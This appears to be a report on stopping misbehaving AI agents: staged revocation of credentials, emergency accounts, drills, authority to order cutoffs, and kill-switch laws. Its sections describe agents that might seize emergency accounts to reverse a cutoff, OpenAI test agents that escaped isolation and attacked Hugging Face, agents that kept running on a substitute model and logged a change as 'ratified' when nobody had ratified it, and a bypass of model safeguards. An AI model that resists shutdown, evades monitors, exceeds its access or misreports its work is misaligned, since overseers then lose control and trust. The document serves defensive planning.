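Microsoft advises every organisation to keep at least two emergency accounts with full administrator rights. These accounts use a different login method from everyday accounts, have credentials that never expire, and are exempt from rules that block logins. Microsoft recommends storing the credentials in separate fireproof safes, sending an alert whenever anyone uses one of the accounts, and testing the accounts at least every 90 days.

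With such an account, an administrator can still order a cutoff when the company's own login server has failed, or when a telephone outage prevents the usual second login step. The account doesn't help if Entra itself is down, so the company also needs a way to reach the bank and the model provider that doesn't depend on its own logins, such as a telephone number and an agreed way of proving who is calling.

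The exemptions that make these accounts useful would also make them valuable to an agent trying to keep its access. An agent that obtained one could reverse the cutoff, even if a rule blocked all other logins. A physical security key in a safe is much harder for an agent to use than a password in a file. The person ordering a total cutoff should leave these accounts active, because the company may need them to restore everything else.

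### Refusing or accepting when the issuer can't answer

A service that can't reach the issuer must either refuse the request (fail closed) or accept it based on old information (fail open). Google's User ID Service failed closed and shut out almost everyone. Entra's backup fails open by default for existing sessions, within limits. As with soft-fail for certificates, failing open is risky if an agent can block the service's connection to the issuer or overload the issuer with requests.

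A service can also change how it responds as an outage continues. On 30 September 2026, some of the gateways that connect companies' networks to Azure couldn't download their settings after a restart. They kept trying for about 30 minutes, then restored the connection with the last settings known to work, according to Microsoft. The reverse order makes more sense for agents' credentials, where a service can accept a recent approval for a short time and then start refusing, because an older approval is more likely to have been revoked since.

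How long to accept an old approval should depend on the action. Cloudflare's users could still read many files when they couldn't write any, and a company can choose a similar division deliberately. These would be reasonable settings for the invoice agent:

| Action | Longest acceptable lag | When the issuer can't answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read purchase orders | 1 hour | Accept a recent approval for up to an hour | The agent might see some data it shouldn't, but refusing would also stop the bookkeepers |
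| Draft a payment for an employee to approve | 1 hour | Accept a recent approval for up to an hour | The employee can reject it before any money moves |
| Send a payment order | 5 minutes | Refuse after 5 minutes; an employee pays urgent invoices | Most invoices can wait, but the bank may not be able to recover a payment |
| Add a supplier or change its account number | None; check every time | Refuse | One false entry could misdirect many later payments |
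| Create a credential or a sub-agent | None; check every time | Refuse | The new credential could remain valid after the outage |
| Withdraw a payment or stop the agent | Not applicable | Accept from an authorised person by another route | The company may need to do this during the outage |

With these settings, a 47-minute outage like Google's would stop the agent's payments for at least 42 minutes. The bank transfers the money the next day anyway, so most suppliers wouldn't notice. The company has a harder choice with the customer-service software, because a customer waiting for an answer notices a delay within minutes. It could let the software answer general questions on an old approval for several hours, but block refunds and account changes until the identity provider recovers.

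## Cutting an agent off in stages

A company makes a partial cutoff when it lets its customer-service software answer questions but blocks it from issuing refunds. This works only if the system that grants access can distinguish between the two actions. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to cut off users according to their nationality. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality, so it cut off everyone.

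### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, the public version, ran behind classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon told officials on the evening of 11 June that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards.

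The next day the government ordered Anthropic to bar every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including those who worked at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore withdrew both models from all users and left its other models running.

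That evening Willison sent Fable 5 a short request about once a minute to see when it would stop answering (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Anthropic gave the time of the directive in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Two other times come from IsDown's copies of status notices, *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

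| Eastern time, 12 June | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.00 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at Anthropic |
| 5.21 pm | Anthropic receives the written directive |
| 8.50 pm | Anthropic's status page announces that it has suspended access |
| 9.01 pm | Willison can still use Fable 5 |
| 9.26 pm | Amazon's cloud service announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions |
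| 9.59 pm | Willison's test request fails for the first time |

Willison therefore kept access for more than four and a half hours after the directive arrived, and for over an hour after the status page announced the suspension. Axios reports that Anthropic's chief executive and other officials were talking to the administration for some of that time, after they learned of the order. Nobody has published how long the technical work took.

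A partial cutoff can only use distinctions that the access system already records. Anthropic left Willison's API key active, and the error message told users to switch to Opus 4.8, an older Claude model that the same key could still reach. Anthropic could withdraw access one model at a time because every request specifies a model. It couldn't withdraw access by nationality in the same way, because requests carry no trustworthy record of the user's nationality.

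The first stage of restoring access separated customers by organisation. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. Anthropic said these organisations "operate and defend critical infrastructure", in a statement quoted in Fatimah's *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026). The government listed them in an annex to its letter and allowed their foreign employees to use the model too, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic now had to know only which organisation a customer belonged to, which a provider already needs to know for billing.

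The government lifted its controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the model worldwide on its own services the next day. Customers using it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited longer. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The restriction had shrunk from two whole models to one kind of request, but Anthropic couldn't have used the narrower restriction on 12 June because the classifier didn't exist yet.

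Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous systems, that this return followed a sequence and depended on evidence, which existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect. A company can prepare for a similar sequence by recording each agent's task, the customer it serves and who delegated work to it. It also needs to mark which of the agent's actions are irreversible.

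### What customers lost

Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reports that developers found automated work frozen mid-task and that companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* concludes that this limited the immediate effect on organisations. A suspension a few months later would probably have done more damage.

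The effect on users depended on how each customer's software handled the loss of the model. GitHub removed Fable 5 from all its Copilot coding products that day and left the other Claude models available (GitHub, 2026). At GitLab, another service for storing and editing code, everyone who had chosen Fable 5 in the agent chat got an error and had to pick another model by hand. The errors stopped building up only after engineers removed the model from the product, according to GitLab's incident record, *2026-06-13* (2026).

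According to the publisher O'Reilly, Gene Kim, who writes books about running software reliably, had used Fable 5 to finish a personal system of about 50,000 lines of code, run by several long-lived agents. When the model disappeared, two of those agents switched to Opus 4.8 in the middle of a conversation and carried on. One kept labelling its log entries "Fable" all day. A change marked "ratified" reached the main copy of the code although nobody had ratified anything, and the dashboard stayed green. Kim stopped a dozen timers and the list of scheduled jobs, but one job still ran at three in the morning.

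The weaker model struggled partly because an out-of-date help message wrongly indicated that a central command didn't exist. Opus took the message as correct and stopped. Fable had checked the source code, found the command and used it. Kim recovered in a few hours, after finding nearly finished documentation that Fable had drafted but never saved to the project. Two fresh Opus sessions, given only those documents, got the system stable again.

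Kim's agents kept working, which is alarming for anyone trying to stop a dangerous agent. Before a company withdraws a model to stop an agent, it must turn off automatic switching for that agent. Otherwise the agent will just run on a different model. A company may want harmless software to switch, but it should choose the substitute itself, and some work has to go back to people. Gartner advises against relying on the provider's default. It recommends ranking processes by how critical, autonomous and reversible they are, and pausing those that can't tolerate a weaker model or different safety behaviour.

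A clear refusal is safer than a silent switch to a substitute that nobody has tested. *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended*, a notice from LLM Gateway, a service that passes requests to many models, describes one way to refuse clearly. In that separate suspension, over a usage-policy matter, requests that name the model get an explicit error, and automatic routing skips it.

The withdrawal also took a tool away from people who defend computer systems, and security specialists asked the government to reverse it for that reason. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, put their number at roughly 100, while Freifeld (2026), reporting for Reuters, counted more than 80. Anthropic added that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws that Amazon's report described Fable 5 finding. If so, the ban did little to prevent that particular misuse.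 Nobody has measured how much protection was lost, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in the answer, but a cutoff's harms include the loss of whatever useful protection the system was providing.

### Seven stages

The table uses the example of the company with 40 agents. Four of them process invoices, and one of those four is behaving strangely. The stages run from narrowest to widest.

| Stage | Credential or permission to change | Check before going wider | Work already under way | Fallback for those who depend on it |
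|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze new credentials | Every issuer refuses the agent new permissions, keys, registrations and sub-agents | No issuer's list shows a credential created since the freeze | Let it continue | Employees take over any job that needs a new sub-agent |
| 2. Remove irreversible actions | The agent loses the right to pay, delete, or change a supplier's details; the bank refuses its orders | A harmless test of each action fails, and the bank confirms its block | Ask the bank to withdraw pending orders | An employee pays urgent invoices |
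| 3. Limit the rate | One limit covers the agent and its sub-agents together | Their combined requests stay under the limit on every route | Queue it up to a set length and refuse the rest | The other invoice agents take urgent work |
| 4. Suspend the agent | Its identity, its own API key and any employee login it can use | Every service refuses it for longer than the longest known lag | Save its task list and mark half-finished invoices for review | Another invoice agent, or an employee; a new login for the employee |
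| 5. Suspend its delegates | Every token that derives from the agent's authority | Each token fails or has moved to another valid authority | Hold jobs that have no authority of their own | The purchasing department checks its own orders |
| 6. Suspend one task type or customer | The keys of all four invoice agents; at a model provider, one customer's account | The harm stops, and the other groups still work | Leave new invoices in the mailbox and note the last one handled | Staff process invoices by hand, most urgent first |
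| 7. Withdraw the whole model | Access to the model for every agent, on every platform | Requests fail on every platform, and no suspect agent has switched models | Save the state of every task before restarting any of them | A substitute that the company has tested, or people |

A freeze on new credentials should still let the agent renew the tokens it has. If the identity provider also refuses renewals, an agent with one-hour tokens loses all its access within the hour, and the freeze becomes an unplanned suspension. OAuth makes it possible to allow only renewals, because a program can't use a refresh token to get wider permissions than it already had. The freeze must also cover issuers outside the company, such as the model provider and the certificate authority. It disrupts so little that the person on duty can order it on a first suspicion.

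The next stage is to remove the agent's permission to take irreversible actions, because a rate limit may be too slow to prevent the damage. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes a deletion that took nine seconds. Which permissions to remove depends on the danger. If the invoice agent is paying the wrong people, it can safely keep reading the mailbox, but if it is sending the company's data to an outsider, reading is the irreversible action, because nobody can take back what the outsider has seen. Microsoft's services can be slow to apply a permission change, so administrators using them should revoke the agent's sessions at the same time.

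A rate limit reduces the harm while somebody investigates. Suppose the agent sends 60 payments an hour and the company limits it to six. If all the payments are about the same size, the expected loss falls by 90%. But a rate limit doesn't stop a single large payment, so the company also needs to limit the amount. Both limits have to count the agent and its sub-agents together, or the agent can get around them by dividing the work.

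Suspending the agent before its sub-agents avoids interrupting the purchasing department's order checks. But if harm is reaching the outside world through the sub-agents, the company should suspend them at the same time as the agent.

Stopping an agent halfway through a job can cause damage. Perez compares several ways of interrupting a system, from the single button on an escalator to the ordered shutdown of a process plant, where operators have to stop equipment in sequence. An agent moving supplier records from one database to another is more like the plant. If the company cuts it off partway, some records may be in both databases and some in neither. A trusted program or an employee should finish or reverse the move. The company shouldn't let the suspect agent finish the job just because it started it.

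The last stage has the most places to check. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to affected companies, recommends looking for indirect connections, such as a sales platform that sends its requests to the model. Companies should also check for model aliases, names such as "latest" that point to whichever model the provider has chosen, because a search for the model's exact name would miss them.

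### When to try the narrow cut first

A narrow cut spares innocent users, but if it fails, the harm continues until somebody notices and orders a wider one. Suppose the wide cut always works but causes C in lost service. The narrow cut causes c in lost service and works with probability p. If it fails, the agent does h of harm per minute for d minutes before the company makes the wide cut.

Cost of going wide first = C

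Expected cost of going narrow first = c + (1 − p)(hd + C)

The narrow cut is the better first step when its expected cost is lower, which simplifies to:

c + (1 − p)hd < pC

The left side is the disruption from trying the narrow cut first, plus the expected harm from waiting. The right side is the expected disruption avoided by not having to make the wide cut.

The numbers in this example are invented. The wide cut costs $2 million. The narrow cut costs $20,000 and works 80% of the time, and when it fails, the company takes ten minutes to find out.

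| | Harm of $100,000 a minute | Harm of $1 million a minute |
|---|---|---|
| c + (1 − p)hd | $220,000 | $2.02 million |
| pC | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
| Expected cost, narrow first | $620,000 | $2.42 million |
| Cost, wide first | $2 million | $2 million |
| Better first step | Narrow | Wide |

The two options cost the same when the agent is causing $790,000 of harm a minute. The person on duty will rarely know the harm per minute with any precision, and here a tenfold error changes which option costs less. Calculating each agent's break-even figure in advance is easier, because the person on duty then only has to judge whether the harm is above or below it.

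The best first step depends as much on how quickly the company can detect failure as on the size of the harm. At $1 million a minute, the narrow cut is the better first step if the company can detect failure in less than 7.9 minutes. With a five-minute check, the narrow cut's expected cost falls from $2.42 million to $1.42 million. The early stages, removing the right to pay and limiting the rate, help by reducing the harm per minute. If they reduce it from $1 million to $100,000, the company can afford to suspend one agent and wait to see whether that was enough.

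Several narrow steps in a row can become expensive. At $100,000 a minute, three failed steps of ten minutes each allow $3 million of harm before the company makes the $2 million wide cut it was trying to avoid. If suspending the agent's own identity didn't stop it, the agent probably has access that the inventory missed, so the company should also lower its estimate of p for the next step. Setting a deadline in advance keeps the waits from adding up. For example, the company might decide to suspend all invoice processing if the harm hasn't stopped 15 minutes after the first order.

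The rule also assumes that the wide cut takes effect immediately, which the June withdrawal did not. When the wide cut is slow, the company can order both cuts at the same time and cancel the wide one if the narrow one works. This is useful only if somebody can still cancel the wide cut, so it suits blocking access at a gateway better than deleting keys.

A formula of this kind can't settle a case in which people might die, because the company would first have to put a price on their lives. It also works poorly when a single action does all the harm, such as a payment that empties an account. The company then has to consider whether it can block that action before it happens.

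### Whether stages give a dangerous agent time

One objection to a staged cutoff is that it gives a dangerous agent time to react. An agent whose payments are refused might copy itself, look for a password in the mailbox or damage something before the next stage. It could also infer from each refusal that somebody is trying to stop it.

The freeze comes first because it stops the agent from getting more credentials, which would be its most useful response to being cut off. The company doesn't have to wait after every stage. One person can order the freeze, the removal of irreversible actions and the rate limit in the same minute, since all three are easy to reverse. The checks still matter, but they can run while the next order goes out.

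The objection is right about agents that are already resisting. A slow sequence only helps them, and the company should start at whichever stage fits the danger:

| What the company knows | Where to start |
|---|---|
| The agent has made an odd change that an employee can reverse | Freeze new credentials and limit the rate |
| It is paying the wrong people | Freeze new credentials and have the bank refuse its payments at once |
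| It is sending data to an outsider | Suspend the agent and its delegates |
| It is collecting credentials or looking for ways around refusals | Suspend the agent and its delegates, and revoke every credential they could have read |
| The same bad invoice could have misled all four invoice agents | Suspend invoice processing |
| The harm is severe and nobody can tell which agents are involved | Withdraw the model, with automatic switching turned off |

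A case like the one in the last row occurred in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with about 1,200 agents that it meant to keep apart. Perez recounts how they found a way to communicate, and how 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Suspending one agent would have left 699 attacking. Hugging Face could only block the attack at its own systems, and it stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI could have suspended the agents, but it didn't trace the attack to them until four days later.

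Starting with a broad cutoff doesn't guarantee speed either. Anthropic took hours to withdraw two models, and Amazon also had to act on its own platform. The bank might block one agent's payments in minutes while a model provider is still cutting off access platform by platform. If a narrow cutoff is enough to remove the whole danger, it can be both the fastest and the least disruptive response.

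### Trial interruptions and drills

A company can test parts of a cutoff in advance. A trial interruption mainly tests the inventory. The company tells users that a credential will stop working for a short, fixed period, then disables it and watches what fails. In a cutoff drill, staff carry out the whole procedure on a harmless agent, from the first alarm to the evidence that the revocation is complete, which mainly tests the people and the controls.

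Kim had planned something similar for Fable 5. He expected the model to become unavailable in ten days, so he wanted it to write documentation and a set of test questions with answers. He would then give a fresh Opus session only the code and the documents, and see whether it could answer the questions without help. O'Reilly compares this to Netflix's practice of deliberately breaking parts of its infrastructure to prove that the rest keeps working. Kim had spent about a day on the plan when the government's order came. His trouble that night is good evidence for doing the exercise early and for saving the documentation as soon as it is written.

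The notice for a trial should state when the interruption starts and ends, what might fail, and whom to call. The notice for a planned retirement is a good example to follow. On 3 September 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that it would withdraw four models from Copilot on 2 October and named a replacement for each. The invoice company should keep its notice out of the shared mailbox, because the agent reads the messages there.

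A trial needs to last long enough to have an effect. If the identity provider stops renewing tokens for five minutes, and the 40 agents renew their one-hour tokens at the last moment, only about three of them will try to renew in that time. The company would see a few errors and might wrongly conclude that the other agents don't depend on the identity provider. To reach them all, the interruption has to last a full hour, or the company has to revoke their current tokens too. Blocking the API key at a gateway for five minutes is enough to expose every program that makes a request with it in that time. Deleting the key would be a poor test, because the deletion takes effect slowly and the company can't reverse it.

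A sensible series of trials might start with five minutes on a quiet evening and move on to an hour during the working day, with somebody ready to end the trial if anything important breaks. Before the first trial, the company should test how it will restore access. It should also run a test copy of the monthly payroll program during the interruption, since the real one may not be due to connect then.

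In a drill, a stopwatch and the services' logs can supply most of the numbers:

| What to measure | How | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the alarm to the order | Note when the alert fires and when somebody with authority acts | Harm continues during this time, however good the controls are |
| Revocation lag at each service | Send harmless requests until the last one succeeds | The slowest service sets the lag |
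| Time to notice a failed cut | Secretly leave one route open and see when staff find it | This is d in the decision rule |
| Dependants missing from the inventory | Compare what stopped with the list | Each one is part of the cost C that nobody had counted |
| Silent failures | Check the finished work, and record which model did it | A job can start on time, report no error and still do the wrong thing |
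| Half-finished work | Count the invoices that somebody has to correct by hand | It adds to the cost of both cuts |
| Time until users are working again | Ask the users | Access may return centrally before it returns to them |

People may be slower than the controls. Perez describes an accident in February 2026, when a man was caught at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without anyone pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Deciding to stop an agent is harder, because the danger is less visible and stopping it may cost the company $2 million. Once staff have practised with announced drills, some later drills should therefore be unannounced, like the monthly ones DigiCert began after its delayed revocations.

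The time until users are working again is worth measuring separately, because a fix may not restore everyone's access immediately. On 17 July 2026, a mistaken demand for usage credits locked people out of Fable 5. Anthropic applied a fix 16 minutes after it began investigating, but a copy of the incident record shows that it closed the incident only after 71 minutes (Pulsetic, 2026). Some users had to restart their software to get the model back, and an agent running unattended has nobody to do that.

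Drills can also improve the estimate of p, though slowly. If the narrow cut works in eight drills out of ten, p could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97% (the 95% confidence interval). In the invented example, a company facing $100,000 of harm a minute should try the narrow cut first whenever p is above 34%, so that result is enough to decide. At $1 million a minute the threshold rises to 83.5%, and the same result can't show whether p is above it.

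Running the drill with a harmless agent also makes the cutoff look more reliable than it is, because a harmless agent stops when a service refuses it. For a harder test, the company can copy the invoice agent into a test environment without real money or data and instruct it to keep working by any route it can find. If the copy gets past the cutoff with an employee's password from an old email, the company has found a credential missing from its inventory and can revoke it.

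## Deciding who may order a cutoff and when service may resume

A company can rehearse every stage of a cutoff and still lose an hour during a real one because nobody knows who may order it. The model provider, the bank and the government may also want to stop the invoice agent. All of them need to know in advance what would justify restarting it.

### What each party can know and do

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) uses the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control over a way of stopping an AI system, and notes that this may not be the system's developer or owner. The invoice agent has at least five intervention owners, and a government could give orders to any of them if the law allowed it.

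| Party | What it can see | What it may do | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer (the invoice company) | The agent's task, its mistakes and who depends on it | Revoke its own agent's access at any time | Whether the same model is misbehaving elsewhere |
| Model provider | Requests from all its customers | Suspend a key or account, within its terms of service | Which agent sent a request, and what happened next |
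| Identity provider | Logins and requests for tokens | Mostly what the customer's administrator instructs | What the agent did with a token |
| Certificate authority | Who holds each certificate | Revoke it under industry rules and the customer agreement, unless a court forbids it, as one did with DigiCert | How the agent behaves |
| Bank | Payment orders | Refuse them, as far as its contract allows | Why the agent sent them |
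| Government | Intelligence, and reports from companies | Order others to act, where a statute permits | The details of one company's systems |

The company running the agent knows the most about it, so it should normally be the first to order a cutoff. The model provider knows more about the model, but Perez points out that the provider has financial, legal and reputational reasons to keep the model running. Customers often notice harm first, but they can't inspect the model and have no say in whether it keeps running for anyone else.

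A service that blocks somebody else's agent needs a legal right to do so as well as the technical means. When LinkedIn blocked hiQ, a company that collected data from its site automatically, hiQ won a preliminary injunction against the block. More than five years after the dispute began, a court upheld LinkedIn's contractual ban on automated collection, and hiQ then agreed to stop. Perez expects disputes over blocking AI agents to start from cases like this. The bank's contract with the company should therefore state that the bank may refuse an agent's orders.

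The company's contracts should also require its suppliers to help with a cutoff. According to Perez, no law requires the firms that jointly deploy an agent to cooperate in stopping it. The group of companies that worked together to contain the Conficker computer worm after 2008 relied on goodwill alone, and one participant recalled that it "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

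A California rule for oil refineries is a useful model for deciding who inside the company may order a cutoff. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, the state gave every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge of a unit the authority to order one. The invoice company could let any employee report the agent and let the person on duty suspend it and its sub-agents. The finance director would decide whether to stop all invoice processing, and the chief executive would decide whether to withdraw the model from all 40 agents. The director and the chief executive each need a deputy. If neither the person responsible for a decision nor their deputy answers within ten minutes, the person on duty should be free to give the order.

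### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez examined how often somebody stops an AI system that is causing harm, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. It held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop the method and excluded another 187 in which AI played only an incidental part. In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 stopped in one of these ways:

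| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private organisation's decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic cutoff inside the system | 32 |

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified every incident separately. In about 80% of incidents they agreed on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% did they agree on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez resolved the disagreements under rules set in advance, personally deciding the cases about agents and physical harm. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. Because that sample was small and deliberately chosen, it can't give an error rate, but it shows that the two models can make the same mistake.

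The 80% figure comes from a database of reported incidents, so it doesn't mean that four out of five attempts to stop an AI system fail. A system that somebody stopped before it did much harm is less likely to appear in the database. Perez also counted an incident as having no stop if the harm was already over when the owner withdrew the system. In one such incident, a security robot collided with a small child in a shopping mall and then resumed its patrol, and the mall took its robots out of service within days.

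Perez also found that in 632 of the 972 incidents, a stop would have been possible if somebody had built the technology or held the legal authority. Perez judged that authority was missing in 506 of these and technology in 126. This split depends heavily on the decision to classify deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap. For systems that acted with little supervision, technology was missing more often than authority, in 30 cases compared with five. Only six of those 30 involved software agents, while 23 involved vehicles or robots. The study is good evidence that institutions stop AI systems more often than built-in switches do, but it contains very little about agents like the one that pays invoices.

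### What existing laws require

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop provisions in seven. None of the seven fully explains how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may resume. The forty include thirteen similar American state laws on companion chatbots. If those are counted as one, still only seven of twenty-eight have binding stop provisions.

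The best-known provision, in the EU's AI Act, requires providers of high-risk systems to build in a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. The deployer's staff can use it, and the deployer must suspend its use of the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. But no public authority may press the button, and the Act doesn't define a safe state. A definition for agents would have to cover what happens to jobs an agent has already sent elsewhere.

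Under the EU AI Act, national regulators can order a company to withdraw or recall a high-risk system, and the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act sets no emergency procedure for taking a system out of use within hours. The duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force, and the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. An agent that only pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk even then.

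South Korea and Vietnam come closer to granting an emergency power. In Korea, the head of any central government agency may require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because so many agencies share the power and no institution exists to carry it out. Vietnam's law lets the responsible agency require a temporary suspension after a serious incident.

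The UK had no binding AI law in July 2026, according to Perez. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reported that the government rejected calls for an AI kill switch that September. The headline quotes a warning that superintelligent systems built in the United States would overwhelm Britain even if it had one. A power to shut down data centres would reach only those on British soil, and the invoice agent's model might run abroad. Shutting down a data centre would also be an excessive way to stop one agent. Feldgoise and colleagues contrast disconnecting a single chip with disconnecting a whole data centre, which could interrupt far more services.

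### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the federal government order a cutoff. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. In the text that Lieu published, dated 13 July, it applies to companies that meet all these tests:

- The company operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing, at American cloud prices.
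- It offers the system to others, for example through an online service.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The invoice company would not qualify, but its model provider might. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would work out which companies, models and incidents the law covers. The department would update these definitions every year through the agency.

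Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to require each covered company to maintain the ability to:

- stop inference, which means running the model to produce output;
- end users' access;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the department considers a risk;
- shut the system down.

The provider would usually end or suspend access by disabling API keys and accounts, so it would still need the invoice company's help to single out one agent on a shared key.

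When writing these rules, the department would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and a graduated set of measures, including slowing the model down, restricting one of its capabilities, and moving operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version. According to the sponsors' press release, Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would establish this graduated framework, but the bill's text only requires the department to consider one. The part on emergency orders does not repeat the duty to consider infrastructure. It only requires that the orders be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

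The department could give an emergency order once it had consulted the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determined that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. Four kinds of event count:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
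- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The company would then have to carry out the order, preserve the model's weights (its trained parameters) and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would have to verify compliance by an audit, an inspection or similar means.

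Suppose the order arrives at 6 pm on a Monday. The company has until 6 pm on Wednesday to petition the department to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the company petitions at the last moment, the department has until 6 pm the following Monday to decide, and if it doesn't, the petition counts as refused. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. If the company defies the order, it could be fined up to $20 million a day, or $140 million for that first week. The maximum for other violations is $2 million a day.

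Only the company that received the order could petition or go to the appeals court under these provisions. A hospital that lost access to the model would have to persuade the provider or the department to act on its behalf. The bill also sets no end date for an order and no conditions for resuming service.

At the end of November 2026, the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If it doesn't pass by then, a member will have to reintroduce it in January.

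### The dispute over emergency power

The sponsors argue that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down dangerous models, and they call the use of export law against Anthropic's models in June 2026 awkward. Some critics of that episode agree that clear rules are lacking. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that the United States has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for using it, according to the summary in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). According to Perez, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts".

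The dispute is largely about what the law should contain. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers want kill switches while it remains "dangerously unclear" who would activate them, what they would shut off, and when that would be justified.

The bill is fairly clear about who may order a cutoff, because it names the Secretary of Homeland Security. But companies would have 15 days to report an incident, so the Secretary might not find out in time. An order under the bill would cover the model provider's own systems but not the bank, the identity provider or the company's server, so the invoice agent could lose its model and still have working credentials elsewhere.

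The bill is weakest on when an order is justified. Its definition of loss of control has no minimum level of harm. Read literally, it might cover an agent tricked by a fake invoice into paying the wrong supplier. The order would still have to be proportionate, but the Secretary would be the first to judge whether it was. The Secretary also couldn't act on a credible threat until an incident had occurred, even though the bill's graduated framework starts from a "credible risk".

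The bill also poorly fits the two incidents its sponsors present it as answering, the June withdrawal and the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack began inside a test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released, and the bill excludes incidents within structured testing. The concern in June was that people could get around the model's safeguards, which matches none of the four kinds of incident well. A definition that covered imminent, serious harm, whoever caused it, would suit both cases better.

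Clearer rules would also make it harder to use a cutoff for political ends. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* quotes a critic of the US Department of War, which had threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The critic wrote that the designation was meant for firms under a foreign adversary's control, and summed up the department's message to business as "do business on our terms, or we will end your business". The department was threatening a penalty, not ordering anyone to revoke access, but an official with emergency power over credentials could apply similar pressure within hours.

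Governments sometimes ban a company from using a technology because of its past conduct. In 2024 a court order settling a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores for five years. A judge had to approve the order. A sanction of this kind can wait for a court, so it doesn't need an emergency power.

An official can also act in good faith and stop too much. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government replaced it with another order to the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Stopping every agent that runs on one model because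 of problems with a few would invite the same objection.

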